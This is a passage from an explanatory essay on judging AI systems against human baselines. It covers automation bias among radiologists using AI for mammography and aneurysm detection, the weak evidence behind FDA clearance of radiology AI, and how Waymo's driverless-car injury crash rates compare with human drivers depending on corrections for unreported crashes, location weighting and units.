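In Radpour's example, the model misses 30 hazards in 100. A person who overlooks 29% of those, as the readers did with cancers when working without AI, would leave about 9 unnoticed. A person who overlooks 61%, as the readers did with AI, would leave about 18, even if they acted on every correct alert. The person alone misses 20, so a gain of 14 points would shrink to about 2. This is only a rough guide because cancers and laboratory hazards differ, but the effect is clearly large enough to determine whether the model is worth having.

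With the AI's help, the readers recalled fewer of the healthy women it had wrongly flagged, so they were not simply copying it. Their specificity for these women rose from 21% to 39%. Low scores may have reassured the readers, since the system scores each region it marks and shows everything that scores at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area by themselves, but only two did with the AI, which gave its marked regions scores of 10% to 35%.

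Both changes could also come partly from readers using a higher threshold for recall in the second round. Every reader worked without AI first, so the study cannot separate the AI's influence from other changes between rounds. Eye-tracking offers some support for less careful reading. With AI, readers fixated 0.44 times a second on the cancers it had missed, compared with 0.47 without it. That 6% drop seems unlikely to explain most of the fall from 71% to 39%.

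False alarms had more influence in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers looking for weak spots in the brain's blood vessels. When the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. It fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and did not change among the most experienced. Each percentage rests on only 30 ratings by three people, so it is far from certain that experts are unaffected, and experience only partly protected readers in the study by Dratsch and colleagues.

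These experiments contain many more AI errors than a clinic would see. If an AI missed 10% of cancers instead of 30%, a 32-point fall in the readers' sensitivity on the cancers it missed would mean they missed about 3 more cancers in every 100. The AI could easily make up for that by pointing out others that the readers would have missed. In a 2025 study reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and were more accurate overall with AI than without it. The Swedish screening trial also found higher sensitivity with AI support. AI support can therefore have a net benefit despite automation bias, but only a comparison with unaided readers can show whether it does.

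Forming an opinion before opening the AI's output might reduce the bias, and Pesapane advises radiologists to do this in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* This keeps the first reading independent, but shared blind spots remain and the radiologist can still abandon a correct opinion afterwards. It also saves little time, and saving time is often a reason for buying the system. A hospital could check whether the habit works by recording both the first and final opinions. The first opinions would also give it an unaided human error rate on its own patients.

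### Approval of medical devices

According to Pesapane, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,100 AI devices for radiology, about three-quarters of all the medical AI it has authorised. That total does not show how many of them have been compared with clinicians. The FDA usually requires manufacturers of such products to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Some manufacturers do run reader studies, but equivalence to an older device does not mean a device is as good as a doctor. If nobody compared the older device with doctors, equivalence to it does not show how the new one compares with them.

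Computer-aided detection, an older technology that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, shows why clearance is weak evidence of benefit. It won approval in the United States, insurers paid for it, and clinics adopted it widely. Pesapane writes that studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the expected benefit, and he blames both the software and the way radiologists read mammograms with it. Measuring how radiologists performed with and without the software in ordinary screening, before it spread, could have revealed this years earlier.

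A device's accuracy alone would not have been enough. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on whether a doctor and an AI together are more accurate. It describes both automation bias and the opposite problem, in which doctors reject AI advice. If radiologists ignore a good system, the hospital pays for it but its error rate stays the same.

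### Driverless cars and the human crash rate

Road safety has a kind of human baseline that laboratories lack, because police forces record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses these records to compare its cars with human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77, so its cars' rate was 82% lower.

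The human rate is an estimate, and several choices affect it. Waymo has to report every known crash to the federal government, but people don't report all of theirs to the police. The US road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported figure by 0.68. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would be 74%.

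Some correction is clearly right, since without one the comparison assumes that drivers report every crash. But 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities and that the figure's margin of error is hard to calculate. The advantage would be 79% if 20% of injury crashes went unreported, and 87% if half did.

Location matters even more. Waymo leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles, and uses human crash rates from the counties where it operates. It then gives more weight to the areas in which its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. The resulting human rates vary widely:

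| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human rate | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the crashes expected of human drivers. Excluding the city lowers the overall reduction in crashes from 82% to 73%, and also removing the correction for unreported crashes lowers it to about 60%. Waymo's cars would still be much safer than the human average, but a reader who saw only the 82% figure would not know how much it depends on San Francisco and the correction.

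Another possible mistake is to mix two units. Waymo's rate and its human benchmark both count crashed vehicles, but official summaries often count crashes, and an average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. Anyone who compared human crashes per mile with Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile would nearly halve the human rate and get a reduction of about 68%. This figure is wrong because it counts every Waymo vehicle that crashes but counts each human crash only once, however many vehicles it involves.

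Results that do not depend on adjusting the human figures for unreported crashes support the published advantage. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag opened and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The airbag figure also helps answer the objection that a taxi without a driver, and often without a passenger, has fewer people in it to injure, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

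The matching is still imperfect. Waymo matches areas, but its data on human mileage are yearly averages, so it cannot adjust for the time of day, even though crashes are more common late at night. Quartz (2026) therefore overstates the match when it describes the comparison as one with people driving identical routes over the same period. Quartz also reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The results therefore don't apply to rural roads, or to snow, since these cities get little of it. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a separate comparison of deaths.

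The comparison group is everyone who drives in these areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right group for measuring how road safety changes if Waymo's cars replace a typical mix of drivers, but it is too easy a standard for claiming that the cars are safer than a careful driver. A passenger who would otherwise have taken a taxi needs the crash rate of professional drivers, which Waymo says no public data provide.

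Waymo has compared its cars with one stricter benchmark, recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than those models and 92% fewer than human-driven vehicles in general, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. The attention and sobriety of the drivers might explain more, but the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is unknown because nobody records how many miles they drive.

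Waymo's lead is large enough that none of these choices reverses it, but they could change the conclusion for a system with a smaller lead. A hypothetical competitor with 3.0 injury crashes per million miles would have 20% fewer than human drivers by the corrected human rate of 3.77, but 17% more by the police figure of 2.56. A regulator who overlooked unreported crashes would keep the competitor's cars off the road, and over 100 million miles human drivers would have about 77 more injury crashes than the cars would have had.

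A regulator could just as easily make the opposite error by approving the same cars for Los Angeles because they beat the five-area average. Human drivers in Los Angeles have 2.49 injury crashes per million miles. Over 100 million miles, the cars would add about 51 injury crashes there, but would prevent about 371 in San Francisco.

Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to argue against waiting until driverless cars are perfect. RAND modelled a system that is only slightly safer than people and found that releasing it early prevents more harm than waiting years for a much better one. That argument requires regulators to know that the system is slightly safer. A car with a crash rate 10% below the human rate corrected for unreported crashes would still be 32% above the uncorrected human rate, so that correction alone could determine whether RAND's argument applies.
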